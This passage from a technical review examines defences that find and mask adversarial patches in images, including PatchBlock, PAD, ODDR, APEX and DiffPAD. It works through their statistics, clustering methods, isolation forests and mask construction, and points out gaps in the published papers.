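Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify the change by treating an image as a Markov random field, a model in which each pixel depends mainly on those around it, so distant windows add little information once the neighbours are known. This approximation is reasonable for most natural images but less so for scenes with a repeated pattern, where a distant window may be very informative. They say the local version is just as effective, but they publish no accuracy figures for the global one.

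According to the paper, the original method makes N² comparisons for N windows, and the new one makes NK, where K is the number of neighbours. With 400 windows and 8 neighbours, the total would fall from 160,000 to 3,200, a factor of 50, but the measured time fell by a factor of only about four. The remaining comparisons, or some fixed overhead, must take up much of the 60 ms.

### PAD's second map

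PAD does not rely on mutual information alone. Its second map looks for spatial heterogeneity, which means that one region has a different image quality from the rest. The defence saves the image again as a JPEG at quality Q and measures how much each pixel changes:

D(x, y, Q) = (1/c) Σ [ f(x, y, i) − f_Q(x, y, i) ]²

The sum runs over the c colour channels, f is the original pixel value and f_Q is the value after recompression.

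This works because JPEG compression rounds the image's frequency components to multiples of a step size that depends on the quality setting. A component that earlier compression rounded to 24 with a step of 8 stays at 24 if the new step is also 8, but becomes 20 if the new step is 10. A region therefore changes least when Q is close to the quality at which it was last saved. The patch changes more than the background and appears bright in the map when Q matches the background, but appears dark when Q matches the patch.

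Detailed texture also changes more under compression than a plain surface does. PAD smooths and normalises the map to reduce this effect. A caption or logo pasted into a harmless picture would probably still stand out, because it too came from a different source than the rest of the image.

The recompression map is less informative when the patch is a printed object, because the same camera then records the patch and the scene together. *PAD* reports that recompression tended to work better than mutual information against digital patches, while mutual information tended to work better against physical ones. The published settings give the two maps equal weight. In the tests on YOLOv8n, the combination was better than recompression alone for two of five digital patches, equal for one and slightly worse for the other two. The main reason to combine the maps is therefore that the defender may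 not know which type of patch will appear.

PAD sorts the combined values within each image and keeps those above the 80th percentile. This threshold adapts to the scene without any statistics from clean images, but roughly a fifth of the image passes it whether or not there is a patch. In a 224 × 224 image, that is about 10,000 pixels, while a 38 × 38 patch has only 1,444. Even if PAD found the whole patch, about 86% of what it kept would be background. It depends on later steps to remove this excess, including a clean-up of small scattered areas and a segmentation model that finds the outlines of objects.

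### Covering part of the image and watching the output

All these scores depend only on the image, not on the model under attack. A defender can instead cover part of the image, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. If covering a small square at the edge of a photograph changes the answer from "toaster" to "banana", that square is suspicious even if it looks ordinary.

Themis uses this idea sparingly. As Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, describe it, the defence first slides a window over the feature map M, the grid of activations from the network's first convolutional layer. It counts a neuron as important if

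M(i, j) ≥ β · max(M)

where β is a fraction between 0 and 1. A window becomes a candidate if it contains more than θ important neurons. Themis then covers the candidates and decides whether there is an attack from the effect on the model's output. Because it tests only the candidates, it needs far fewer runs of the model than covering every position would.

Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy does cover the whole image, one position at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, define the score of an image I as

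H_SMCE(I) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

Here n is the number of positions of a dark square, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j when the square is at position i. The entropy is that of the model's output probabilities, not of the pixels. It is 0.08 bits if the model gives 99% to one class and 1% to another, and 1 bit if it gives 50% to each. The average is high when the model becomes uncertain at many positions.

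Li and colleagues illustrated the effect with a ResNet-18 classifier and a 7 × 7 square. Covering parts of a clean image hardly changed the prediction, while an attacked image gave unstable predictions with much lower confidence. Across more than 1,800 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacked versions had clearly higher scores.

However, the nine attacks in these tests, like FGSM and PGD, added faint noise to the whole image, so the results may not carry over to patches. A strong patch makes the model confidently wrong, and the model should stay that way until the square covers most of the patch. In the earlier example, a 40-pixel square moving in steps of 8 hid more than half of a 38-pixel patch at only 12 of 576 positions. If the entropy were 1 bit at those 12 positions and 0.08 bits everywhere else, the average would rise only from 0.08 to 0.10.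 A patch defence would do better to keep the 576 values separate and look for where the model's answer changes, which would also show where the patch is.

The main advantage of covering a window over computing its pixel statistics is that covering measures the window's influence on the model. A smooth patch with few colours might pass both a gradient test and an entropy test, but covering it should still change the model's answer. A garish shop sign that has no effect on the model would not be flagged.

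The most serious false alarm comes from the object itself, since covering the banana may change the classifier's answer as much as covering the patch. *Local Gradients Smoothing* documents a similar problem with digital watermarking, a defence that processes the region the model relies on most. With that defence, the classifier was right on 67.7% of images with a small LaVAN patch but only 52.8% of clean images. In clean images, that region was usually the real object, so the defence damaged what the classifier needed to identify.

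Running the model repeatedly is also slow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 17.9 ms for one run of ResNet-50 on their laptop's graphics processor. At that speed, processing 576 positions one at a time would take about 10 seconds, compared with 60 ms for PatchBlock's local mutual information. Processing the positions in batches would reduce the time, but probably not to 60 ms. The defence also needs access to the model, and Themis needs the model's internal activations as well, so the operator may have to set up the defence again when the model changes.

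Attackers may be able to exploit this dependence on the model. *Jujutsu* notes that earlier work manipulated saliency maps, though by changing the entire image. Multiple patches can also be a problem, because covering one may have no effect if another pushes the model towards the same wrong answer. Themis assumes at most one patch per image.

### The weakness of a single threshold

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested how much two of these scores depend on the threshold. They made versions of 3,334 ImageNet images with one, two and four patches. For each version they counted the important neurons, as Themis does, and the windows with high entropy, the property Jedi uses. In both cases the threshold was a fraction β of the highest value in the image.

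The counts separated clean from patched images at some values of β but overlapped at others. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also point out that once a defender fixes β, an attacker can design a patch whose count looks normal at that value. Their test does not reproduce Jedi's own threshold formula, which uses statistics from clean images, but that formula also produces a single cut-off for each image.

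The SpaNN detector applies many values of β to the activations of an early layer. At each value, it counts the important neurons, groups them into clusters and measures how spread out the clusters are. A small trained network then classifies the image based on how these measurements change as β rises. An attacker would have to make the measurements look normal across the whole range of β, which is harder than doing so at a single value. The drawbacks are that the defender has to train the classifier and that its output indicates only whether the image contains an attack.

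### Combining several scores

APEX (*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, USENIX Security 2026) combines three of the statistics described above. Wang, Ni and colleagues designed it for patches that are tiny, irregular in shape or similar to the background. They say earlier methods fail on these patches because of signal dilution, in which the many ordinary pixels in a scene drown out the patch's unusual ones.

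APEX therefore first narrows the search. It runs an object detector with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.1, crops the detected boxes around people or other protected objects, and scores each crop separately. Wang and colleagues argue that a patch that hides a person usually pushes the detector's confidence below the normal threshold of about 0.5, but not below 0.1. In their preliminary tests at the lower threshold, YOLOv3 found 96.8% of the people in the INRIA photographs and 80.9% of those in the larger MS COCO set. If the detector misses a person and no other box covers the same area, APEX never examines the patch.

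Within each crop, the defence blurs the picture and computes the mutual information between neighbouring windows. The blur weakens fine natural texture such as leaves or fabric, whereas the larger blocks of colour in a patch tend to survive it. This reduces one source of false alarms, but blank areas remain a problem because they have low mutual information even when nothing is wrong. APEX therefore adjusts the mutual-information map E with the local entropy:

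heat = E × (1 + 0.5 H̃)

where H̃ is the entropy of a 9 × 9 window, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a blank wall and a patch both have a suspicion score of 0.8. If the wall has H̃ = 0 and the patch has H̃ = 1, the wall stays at 0.8 and the patch rises to 1.2.

That correction makes sense only if a high E marks a window as suspicious. Wang and colleagues say that mutual information drops sharply at a patch, yet their equations define E as the mutual information itself and keep the highest values. PAD presents the same puzzle, and in both cases the program may contain an inversion that the equations omit. The formula counts pairs over all 256 brightness levels, so it is also subject to the small-sample error that inflates the scores of noisy windows, although the blur should reduce that error.

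A patch with the same colours and texture as its background may not affect this map. For such cases, APEX adds a boundary map, computed at full, half and quarter resolution. At each resolution, it measures how abruptly the strength and direction of the gradient change across the image. Local Gradients Smoothing measures only the gradient's strength, so a steep but even change from light to dark scores high with that method but close to zero in the boundary map. The outline of a pasted square should score high in the boundary map even if its interior blends in.

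The boundary map probably also produces false alarms. In a nearly uniform sky, the gradient is so weak that camera noise determines its direction, and the formula for changes in direction does not account for the gradient's strength. Corners and crossing edges would also score high. Adding the two maps helps reduce these false alarms because a place that scores high in only one map is less likely to pass the threshold. However, it also makes a patch that shows up in only one map easier to miss.

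APEX weights the two maps equally and keeps values above the 85th percentile of the combined map, so about 15% of the heat map passes even when there is no patch. Wang and colleagues chose these values, along with the blur size and the overlap required by the segmentation step, by testing 625 combinations. They describe APEX as needing no prior knowledge of patches. It does not train a model on patches, but they chose its settings by how well it located them, so those settings may need adjusting for very different kinds of patches.

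## Finding the odd windows within one image

A defence can treat each window as a list of pixel values and look for lists that are unlike the others in the same image, without deciding in advance what makes a patch unusual. *Anomaly Unveiled*, ODDR and PatchBlock all do this, with different detectors. They need no clean photographs because they compare each window with the rest of the image. The approach depends on patch windows being both rare and different from the other windows.

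### Windows as points

Treating each of the 1,200 numbers in a flattened 20 × 20 window as a coordinate makes the window a point in 1,200-dimensional space. A 40 × 40 window is a point in 4,800-dimensional space. Windows with nearly the same pixels in the same places are close together, and an odd window should be far from the others.

However, this comparison is sensitive to small shifts. For example, if a black-and-white checkerboard floor with 10-pixel squares is cut into 20-pixel windows at a stride of 10, each window is the exact negative of its neighbour. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the distance between the two is √1,200, or 34.6, the largest possible. A plain grey window is only 17.3 from either of them, so by this measure each checkerboard window is closer to plain grey than to the window next to it.

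Sharp natural textures such as gravel and leaves have the same problem in a milder form. Their windows scatter widely, so many have no close neighbours, while windows of sky or painted wall bunch together. A patch should therefore be easy to isolate on a smooth background and harder on a leafy one. Comparing histograms of the pixel values would remove the sensitivity to shifts but also discard the arrangement of the pixels.

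### Mahalanobis distance

The ordinary distance between a window and the average window treats all differences alike. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the pixel values normally vary:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is a window, μ is the average window, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel value varies and how each pair of values varies together.

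Two neighbouring pixels can show how Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance. Suppose that, across the windows of an image, each pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 20 levels and the two have a correlation of 0.9. In one window, both pixels are 20 levels above average. In another, one is 20 above and the other is 20 below. Both windows are an ordinary distance of 28.3 from the average, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The second window is much more unusual because these pixels usually rise and fall together. Patch noise often breaks this kind of relationship, so Mahalanobis distance is a sensible choice for finding it.

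Chattopadhyay and colleagues used this distance for the two-peaked plot in *Anomaly Unveiled*, where the patch windows form the farther peak. Their defence flags windows with DBSCAN instead.

The formula needs the inverse of S, but S cannot be inverted at the published settings. Each window contains 4,800 values, and a 224-pixel colour image yields only 576 windows. Once their average is subtracted, the windows can vary in at most 575 of the 4,800 possible directions. S therefore has zero variance in at least 4,225 directions, and inverting it would require dividing by zero. The paper's definition assumes that S can be inverted, and the paper does not explain how the inversion was done.

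A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only in the directions where the data vary. It would not have produced the two peaks, because if n windows vary in n − 1 directions, it gives every window exactly the same distance, (n − 1)/√n. For 576 windows that is 575/24, or about 24, whether the window shows a patch or sky. With so many dimensions, each window has a direction of its own, and dividing by the variance removes the differences in scale between those directions.

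Chattopadhyay and colleagues must therefore have done something else. They may have reduced each window to fewer numbers, added a small constant to the variances, or ignored the correlations. These choices can give quite different results. Ignoring the correlations, for example, would give both windows in the two-pixel example a distance of 1.4.

The ODDR paper repeats the measurement and also finds two peaks. It has the same problem, because 441 windows are too few to produce an invertible matrix for 1,200 values. Both papers appear to describe the plot for a single attacked image. The plots suggest that a patch can stand out clearly from its scene, but they don't show how often it does. Another researcher could not reproduce them from the formula alone.

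The patch also affects the distribution it is compared with. At 40/8, a 38-pixel patch overlaps 81 to 100 of the 576 windows. These windows pull the average towards the patch and increase the variance in the directions where the patch is unusual, which reduces their own distances. A larger patch would have a stronger effect.

### Grouping similar windows with DBSCAN

DBSCAN is a clustering algorithm from 1996 that finds dense groups of points and labels the remaining points as noise. Its two settings are the radius eps, which is the maximum distance between two neighbouring points, and minPts, which is the minimum number of points a neighbourhood must contain to count as dense.

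In DBSCAN, a core point has at least minPts points within eps, including itself. Core points within eps of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other point within eps of a core point joins that core point's cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise, and *Anomaly Unveiled* flags the corresponding windows.

The table applies these rules to six points in two dimensions, with eps = 1 and minPts = 3.

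| Point | Position | Points within eps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | A, B, C | Core point |
| B | (1.5, 1) | A, B, C, D | Core point |
| C | (1, 1.6) | A, B, C | Core point |
| D | (2.3, 1) | B, D | In the cluster, through B |
| E | (5, 5) | E, F | Noise |
| F | (5.4, 5) | E, F | Noise |

With minPts = 2, E and F would become core points and form their own cluster, so the algorithm would no longer label them as noise. Similarly, if a patch's windows resemble each other and minPts is too low, they could form a second cluster, which the defence would ignore.

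Setting minPts to 101 would stop the 81 to 100 windows that touch a 38-pixel patch from forming a cluster by themselves. But each ordinary part of the scene would also need at least 101 similar windows to form a cluster, so the defence might flag a cup on a table just because the cup is small.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tuned eps and minPts for classification accuracy and report values of 0.4 and 1201. A 224-pixel image has only 576 windows, so none could meet that minimum and the defence would label every window as noise. The reported accuracy would then be very hard to explain, so the program must have differed from the description.

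The minPts value of 1,201 may be left over from tests with 20-pixel colour windows, the smallest size tested in the paper. A common rule of thumb sets minPts to at least one more than the number of dimensions, and 20 × 20 × 3 + 1 is 1,201. At a stride of 5, which was also in the tested range, a 224-pixel image would give 1,681 such windows, enough for a cluster to form.

A larger image or separate colour channels might also explain the setting, but the paper mentions neither. An image 312 pixels wide gives 1,225 windows at 40/8, but a core point would need 98% of them as neighbours, which is unlikely in most photographs. Treating the three colour channels as separate windows would give 1,728 windows on a 224-pixel image, and a core point would need about 70% of them as neighbours.

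The value of eps is just as hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the distance function. If it is Euclidean distance between windows of 4,800 values, each scaled from 0 to 1, then a distance of 0.4 corresponds to a typical difference of only 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 per value. Two plain walls that differed by 2 levels would be 0.54 apart, too far to be neighbours, and almost any real texture would be classed as noise.

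Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, has the opposite problem. A window of uniform random noise is about 0.13 from a plain grey window, so with an eps of 0.4 the two would count as neighbours and the patch would not be flagged as an outlier. That eps might work with another distance or after rescaling the windows, but the paper describes neither.

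Even with suitable settings, a single radius, eps, applies to the whole image. Windows of sky may differ very little from each other, while windows of grass differ a lot. An eps small enough to separate a patch from the sky may therefore label the grass as noise, and increasing it enough to group the grass may also add the patch to that group.

DBSCAN has one advantage for this task, because it doesn't have to label a fixed number of windows as noise. With well-chosen settings, it would label none in an image of a fairly uniform scene, and the defence would leave the image unchanged.

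### Isolating windows with random cuts

ODDR scores its windows with an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a window from the others. An isolation forest therefore needs neither a distance function nor a radius.

ODDR builds each tree in the forest from a random 30% of the windows, which is 132 of the 441 in a 224-pixel image. It picks one of the 1,200 coordinates at random, such as the red value of the top-left pixel, and a random threshold between the lowest and highest values of that coordinate. It separates the windows whose value is below the threshold from the rest, then splits each group again in the same way. It stops splitting a group when the group contains a single window or only identical ones, or when the tree reaches its maximum depth.

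Isolating an unusual window tends to take only a few cuts. Suppose five windows have the values 100, 102, 105, 108 and 240 at the chosen coordinate. A random threshold between 100 and 240 has a 94% chance of landing above 108, which isolates the last window with one cut. Isolating the window at 105 takes at least two cuts and usually more.

A sequence of cuts can also pick out an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, a scene might contain plain windows, each with a single brightness between 60 and 200, and one patterned window in which pixel A is 90 and pixel B is 160. Neither value is unusual. If the first cut is on pixel A at 120, the patterned window is grouped with the plain windows darker than 120. In that group, a random cut on pixel B has a 40% chance of landing between 120 and 160, which separates the patterned window from all the plain ones.

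The path length h is the number of cuts before a window reaches the end of its branch. To turn it into a score, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare its average over all trees, E(h), with the average path expected in a random tree of n windows:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

score = 2^(−E(h)/c(n))

H(i) is approximately ln(i) + 0.577. For n = 132, H(131) is about 5.45, so c is 10.90 − 1.98, or about 8.9. A window with an average path of 4 cuts scores 2^(−4/8.9), or 0.73. One with an average path of 8 scores 0.54, and one whose average path equals c, the expected length, scores 0.5. Scores near 1 indicate a likely outlier.

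ODDR limits tree depth to log₂ 132 rounded up, which is 8, slightly less than c. If the path length is only a count of cuts, as the paper defines it, no window can score below 0.54. Isolation forests normally avoid this by adding an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate windows still grouped together at the limit. ODDR's trees store the group sizes required for this estimate, but the paper doesn't say that the score uses it. A minimum score of 0.54 would affect the meaning of the scores more than the order of the most unusual windows.

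The ODDR paper also gives two different numbers of trees, 500 for the experiments and a fixed value of 100 in its section on tuning. Using more trees makes the ranking more stable. If the length of a window's path varied by about two cuts from tree to tree, its average would be uncertain by about 0.2 cuts with 100 trees and 0.09 with 500. Both uncertainties are much smaller than the gap between a path of 4 and a path of 8, but they could change the order of windows close to the cut-off. Scoring takes about five times as long with 500 trees as with 100.

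An isolation forest built on raw pixels responds strongly to extreme brightness and colour. In an image of a dark street, a window filled by a white lamp has the highest value at nearly every coordinate, so almost any first cut can isolate it. The forest can therefore produce false alarms on plain objects that a fixed statistic such as gradient or entropy would score near zero because they contain no detail.

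### Flagging a fixed share of the windows

ODDR sorts the windows by score and flags the top (1 − c) × n, where c is a confidence setting unrelated to the c(n) in the score. In the main experiments c was between 0.80 and 0.85, so ODDR flagged the top 15% to 20%, or 66 to 88 of the 441 windows.

A 38-pixel patch away from the border overlaps 25 to 36 windows. Even if the forest ranks all of them as the most anomalous, ODDR also flags 30 to 63 windows that contain no part of the patch. It relies on its next stage to remove these false alarms by discarding clusters of fewer than 20 to 30 windows.

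ODDR also flags 66 to 88 windows when the image has no patch, because the published algorithm ranks the windows by score but ignores how high the scores are. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, an image in which a large share of the windows score around 0.5 probably has few outliers. The algorithm could use this by also requiring a flagged window to score at least 0.6, which for 132 windows means an average path of about 6.6 cuts or fewer. This would leave many uniform scenes untouched, though experiments would have to determine the best threshold.

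Flagging fewer windows risks missing part of the patch. The tuning range for the confidence setting extends to 0.95, where ODDR would flag only 22 windows, too few to include all those touching a 38-pixel patch and barely enough to form a cluster of the minimum size. This fits the paper's observation that robust accuracy changes little with the setting up to a certain point, after which the curve bends. Flagging too many windows seems to harm accuracy on patched images less than missing part of the patch does.

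The ODDR paper reports that isolation forests outperformed clustering methods such as DBSCAN, increasing the overlap between the flagged cluster and the true patch by up to 20% on ImageNet. This is the only direct comparison of the two detectors in these papers. The paper gives the largest gain, not the average, and does not report its DBSCAN settings. Since DBSCAN's results depend heavily on eps and minPts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the isolation forest and how much from tuning.

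### PatchBlock's targeted cuts

Many random cuts fall at coordinates or thresholds that separate the data poorly. *An Optimized Computational Framework for Isolation Forest* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed choosing the ones that separate it best. PatchBlock uses this idea in what its paper calls a fast isolation forest.

At each step, the algorithm picks several coordinates at random and looks for the best threshold on each. It measures the quality of a threshold v with a separability index:

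Sep(v) = √( (m₁ − m₂)² V / (V₁ + V₂) )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average values on the two sides of the threshold, V₁ and V₂ are the variances on each side, and V is the variance of all the values. The index is high when the two groups are far apart and each is tightly packed. The algorithm then cuts the coordinate with the highest index.

For the values 100, 104, 108, 112, 240 and 244, a threshold between 112 and 240 has an index of about 1,780. A threshold between 104 and 108 has an index of only about 72, because it leaves 108 and 112 on the same side as 240 and 244. A targeted tree always splits between 112 and 240, while a random tree might split at either threshold.

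To save time, PatchBlock skips some thresholds as it moves through the sorted values. When the index is falling, it takes larger steps, each between 1.5% and 3% of the number of values. This helps with large datasets, but an image yields few windows. At a stride of 10, PatchBlock's 50-pixel kernel gives 324 windows on a 224-pixel image, and the 30% sample for each tree contains 97. The larger steps are therefore only about 1.5 to 3 values long and skip very few thresholds.

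Separability can be high even when neither group is rare. Suppose a coordinate has 60 values around 200 from the sky, 60 values around 80 from the grass and a single value of 250 from a patch. If the sky and grass values each have a standard deviation of 5, the index for separating sky from grass is about seven times as high as the index for separating the patch from everything else. The first targeted cut would therefore split sky from grass, and only a later cut would isolate the patch. This delay matters little in a simple scene, but in a scene with many distinct surfaces it could last several cuts. Targeted cuts also change the typical path length, so the comparison with c(n), which assumes random trees, becomes less exact.

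The PatchBlock paper says that targeted cuts make the forest converge faster. It reports the running time of the whole defence and the time saved by its local mutual information, but it does not compare the fast forest with an ordinary one. The paper is also unclear about what the forest receives as input. Its overview says that this stage uses mutual information together with the forest, but its algorithm passes the windows themselves to the forest. If mutual information were added to a window's 7,500 pixel values, it would rarely be a candidate for a cut. If the forest received only mutual information, it would have just one coordinate and would not need to choose among several.

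The share of windows that PatchBlock flags is also uncertain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report an optimal threshold of 1%, but their algorithm, like ODDR, flags the top (1 − c) × n windows, so setting c to 1% would flag 99% of them. They almost certainly mean that the defence flags the top 1%. How many windows that is depends on the stride, which the paper does not give. The table shows the number for 50-pixel windows on a 224-pixel image.

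| Stride | Windows in the image | Top 1% | Windows touching a 38-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 0.2 | 1 to 4 |
| 25 | 49 | 0.5 | 9 to 16 |
| 10 | 324 | 3 | 64 to 81 |
| 5 | 1,225 | 12 | 289 to 324 |

At a stride of 25 or more, 1% of the windows is less than one window, so the result depends on how the program rounds. At a stride of 10, the defence flags about three windows. That can be enough, because at this stride at least one 50-pixel window always contains the entire 38-pixel patch. PatchBlock would then alter far less of the image than ODDR, but it could tolerate far fewer wrongly flagged windows. If all three flagged windows fell on a lamp and a shop sign, the patch would remain untouched.

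### When patches are not few and different

Isolation forests assume that anomalies are few and different. Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that even naturalistic patches are outliers, but this addresses only whether patch windows are different. Whether they are few depends on the size and number of the patches, both of which the attacker may be able to choose.

By a rough calculation, larger patches get lower anomaly scores. Suppose that two cuts separate the patch windows from the background, and that separating m patch windows from each other takes about c(m) more. ODDR's sample of 132 windows would include about 9 that touch a 38-pixel patch, with an average path of about 5.5 cuts and a score of 0.65. A 100-pixel patch, which covers 20% of the image, would contribute about 40 windows, with an average path of 8.5 cuts and a score of 0.52, close to that of an ordinary window. These windows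 might still rank above the background, but the patch touches 121 to 144 of the image's 441 windows and ODDR flags at most 88, so it could not flag them all.

If a patch is large enough to touch more than half of the windows, a detector may treat the patch as normal and flag the rest of the scene. A patch touches half of the windows when it is about 131 pixels wide (34% of the image) with ODDR's settings, or about 97 pixels wide (19%) with the 40-pixel windows of *Anomaly Unveiled*. The classifier experiments in both papers used patches of up to 50 pixels (5% of the image), so they do not test this limit.

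Several small patches can also use up the quota of flagged windows. Four separate 38-pixel patches touch 100 to 144 windows. If ODDR flagged 66 to 88 windows, all of them on patches and evenly divided, each patch would have 16 to 22 flagged windows. All four clusters could then fall below the minimum size, and ODDR would discard every patch even if it had ranked the windows perfectly.

Larger images reduce this problem. On a 416-pixel image, the size used for person detection in the PatchBlock experiments, ODDR's settings would give 1,600 windows and flag 240 to 320 of them. The ODDR paper says some of its pedestrian photographs contain several patches, and the PatchBlock paper says the same of one of its two detection sets. Neither paper reports results by number of patches, so their good average results could hide failures on images with many patches.

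Attackers have a reason to use several patches even when there is no defence to evade. *IMPACT*, an attack by Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), optimises the shape, location, number and content of irregular patches together. Such an attacker could split the same patch area among more places, so that the patches overlap more windows.

The windows covering a harmless object can also be few and different from the rest. In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, the sky windows are almost identical, while a bird 60 pixels wide touches 49 to 64 windows that look nothing like them. DBSCAN would group the sky windows into the main cluster and could label the bird's windows as noise. ODDR's quota of 66 to 88 windows is large enough to include the whole bird, the part of the image the classifier needs.

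When a patch is added to the same photograph, the bird may be more extreme than the patch. If the bird also touches 64 windows, the quota has room for only 2 to 24 patch windows, and ODDR could suppress the bird and leave the patch in place. The high accuracies in ODDR's experiments suggest that this worst case is not typical, but photographs with one detailed subject on a plain background are common in ImageNet.

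The method fails on crowded scenes for a different reason. In a photograph of a market, most windows contain different objects, edges and colours, so almost any window is far from its neighbours and easy to isolate. A window containing the patch is still rare, but it is not much more unusual than the others.

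## Building the mask, and how closely it matches the true patch

After flagging windows, a defence has to decide which pixels to suppress. Flagged windows seldom line up with the edges of the patch, and some lie elsewhere in the image. The rules for turning flagged windows into a mask differ mainly in how much they assume about the patch's size and shape and how much damage a wrongly flagged window causes.

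### Keeping every flagged window

In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the union of the windows flagged by their DBSCAN defence as the mask, so they need no estimate of the size or number of patches. However, the defence doesn't filter out isolated windows flagged by mistake. If the mask fits a 38×38-pixel patch exactly but also includes one 40×40-pixel window on the far side of the image, the extra 1,600 pixels are more than the patch itself contains and lower the IoU from 1 to 0.47.

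Smaller regions reduce the effect of each mistake. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents ADAV, a defence for self-driving cars that builds its mask from regions of 20 × 20 pixels. When the video stops being consistent over time, ADAV computes a saliency map and masks every region that scores above a threshold. A region masked by mistake hides only 400 pixels of the image. Several small squares can also approximate an irregular patch that a single rectangle would fit badly.

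### A square of fixed size

ODDR masks only clusters that reach its minimum of 20 to 30 flagged windows. It centres a square mask of side d on each cluster's most anomalous window, so a few stray windows at the edge don't enlarge the mask.

How well the mask fits the patch depends on choosing the right d and centre. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tuned d between 5 and 50 pixels and list it among the settings that strongly affect performance. The largest patches in their classifier experiments were also 50 pixels wide. An operator who doesn't know the patch size would have to guess d.

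Even when the mask is the right size, a small error in its centre leaves part of the patch exposed. Suppose a 50 × 50 pixel mask is off by 10 pixels on both axes from a patch of the same size. The two squares share 40 × 40 = 1,600 pixels and together cover 2,500 + 2,500 − 1,600 = 3,400, so the IoU is 0.47. The other 900 pixels of the patch, or 36%, remain exposed. If the mask is off by 10 pixels on only one axis, the IoU is 0.67 and 20% of the patch is exposed.

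ODDR's windows start every 10 pixels, so moving from one window to its diagonal neighbour shifts the mask by 10 pixels on both axes. The error can be larger, because a 20-pixel window can lie wholly inside a 50-pixel patch with its centre 15 pixels from the patch's centre on both axes. A 50-pixel mask centred on that window would miss 51% of the patch. A mask centred on any such window would have to be 80 pixels wide to be sure of covering the patch, and its IoU could then be no higher than 0.39. Averaging the positions of all the windows in a cluster would probably give a more reliable centre.

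Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that the mask covers all or most of the patch because it comes from the region where the outliers cluster. They support this with accuracy figures rather than measurements of the overlap. Against 50-pixel GAP patches, ODDR's robust accuracy on three networks is within two percentage points of the undefended models' clean accuracy. Either the masks are usually closer to the centre of the patch than in the worst cases above, or the classifiers can still label images correctly when part of the patch is exposed.

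### Completing the shape

Jedi uses an autoencoder to shape the final mask. As Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe the algorithm, the autoencoder turns the thresholded entropy map into a new map with continuous values, and a separate threshold determines which pixels go into the mask.

The autoencoder can fill a hole in the mask where part of a patch is plain and has low entropy, which a union of flagged windows would leave exposed. However, it learns what shapes to expect from its training data, and *PAD* criticises this dependence. It might complete an unfamiliar patch badly, or produce a patch-shaped mask over a compact area of leaves.

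Byrd Victorica and colleagues also use Jedi to detect attacks. They run the model on the original image and the masked one, and report an attack if the two labels differ. If the mask covers a harmless hedge and the label stays the same, they report nothing. The detection rate can therefore be good even when masks are inaccurate, as long as they change the label when a patch is present.

### Borrowing outlines from a segmentation model

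After thresholding its heat map, PAD cleans up the remaining regions by opening, closing and then opening them again. Opening removes a layer of pixels from the edge of every region and then adds a layer back, which gets rid of isolated dots and thin bridges. Closing adds the layer first and then removes it, which fills small holes.

The result is still ragged, so PAD also runs Segment Anything, a general model that outlines the regions of an image without having to recognise adversarial patches. For each outline, PAD computes the intersection over area:

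IoA = area(outline ∩ heat map) / area(outline)

If the IoA exceeds 0.5, PAD masks everything inside the outline. For example, if the heat map covers 900 of a patch's 1,444 pixels, the IoA is 0.62 and PAD masks the whole patch, including the 544 pixels the heat map missed. If the heat map covers only 700 pixels, the IoA is 0.48 and PAD masks none of the patch.

The same rule applies to harmless objects, so if the heat map covers 60% of a jacket, PAD removes the entire jacket. The method also depends on how well the segmentation model outlines the patch. Segment Anything might divide a naturalistic patch showing a dog into the dog and its background, in which case PAD would judge each part separately and might mask only one.

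### Estimating the patch's size first

*DiffPAD* slides its window only after estimating how large the patch is. It compares the original image with a copy that its diffusion model has restored from a quarter of the width and height. The patch tends to change more than the scene, so the number of strongly changed pixels gives an estimate of the patch's area. The threshold for this count depends on the image:

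τ = 0.066 × MSE + 14.90

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and restored images. If the MSE is 300, for example, τ is 34.7. If 3,277 pixels of a 256 × 256 image exceed that threshold, the estimated patch covers 5% of the image, which makes it about 57 pixels wide if it is square. DiffPAD then marks every pixel that changed by more than 9, slides a 57-pixel window over this map, and masks the position with the most marked pixels.

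The paper proves that an upper bound on the restoration error rises linearly with the patch's area, but the error itself may not, because a large patch could produce an error far below the bound. The support for the formula therefore comes from experiments, in which the best threshold for each image rose roughly in line with its MSE. These experiments used patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, with 25 examples per attack.

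DiffPAD's mean IoU ranges from 80.4% to 86.7% across GAP and LaVAN patches, two classifiers and the same three patch sizes. For a 57-pixel patch, an IoU of 85% corresponds to a mask shifted by 2 to 3 pixels on both axes, or to a well-centred square mask about 5 pixels too wide. This is very accurate, but DiffPAD was tested on the same attacks, classifiers and patch sizes used to establish the formula. Every image also contained a single square patch, as the method assumes.

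According to the paper, this assumption may fail for irregular patches such as adversarial eyeglasses. Multiple patches are also a problem. Two separate 40-by-40-pixel patches have a combined area of 3,200 pixels, so DiffPAD would look for one patch about 57 pixels wide. Its window could completely cover one of the two patches and leave the other exposed.

In an ablation of DiffPAD without patch localisation, the classifiers received a restored image in which the patch was degraded but still present, and robust accuracy was 69.5–72.9%. Locating and masking the patch, without repainting it, raised robust accuracy to 80.1–82.1%.

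### How to read an IoU

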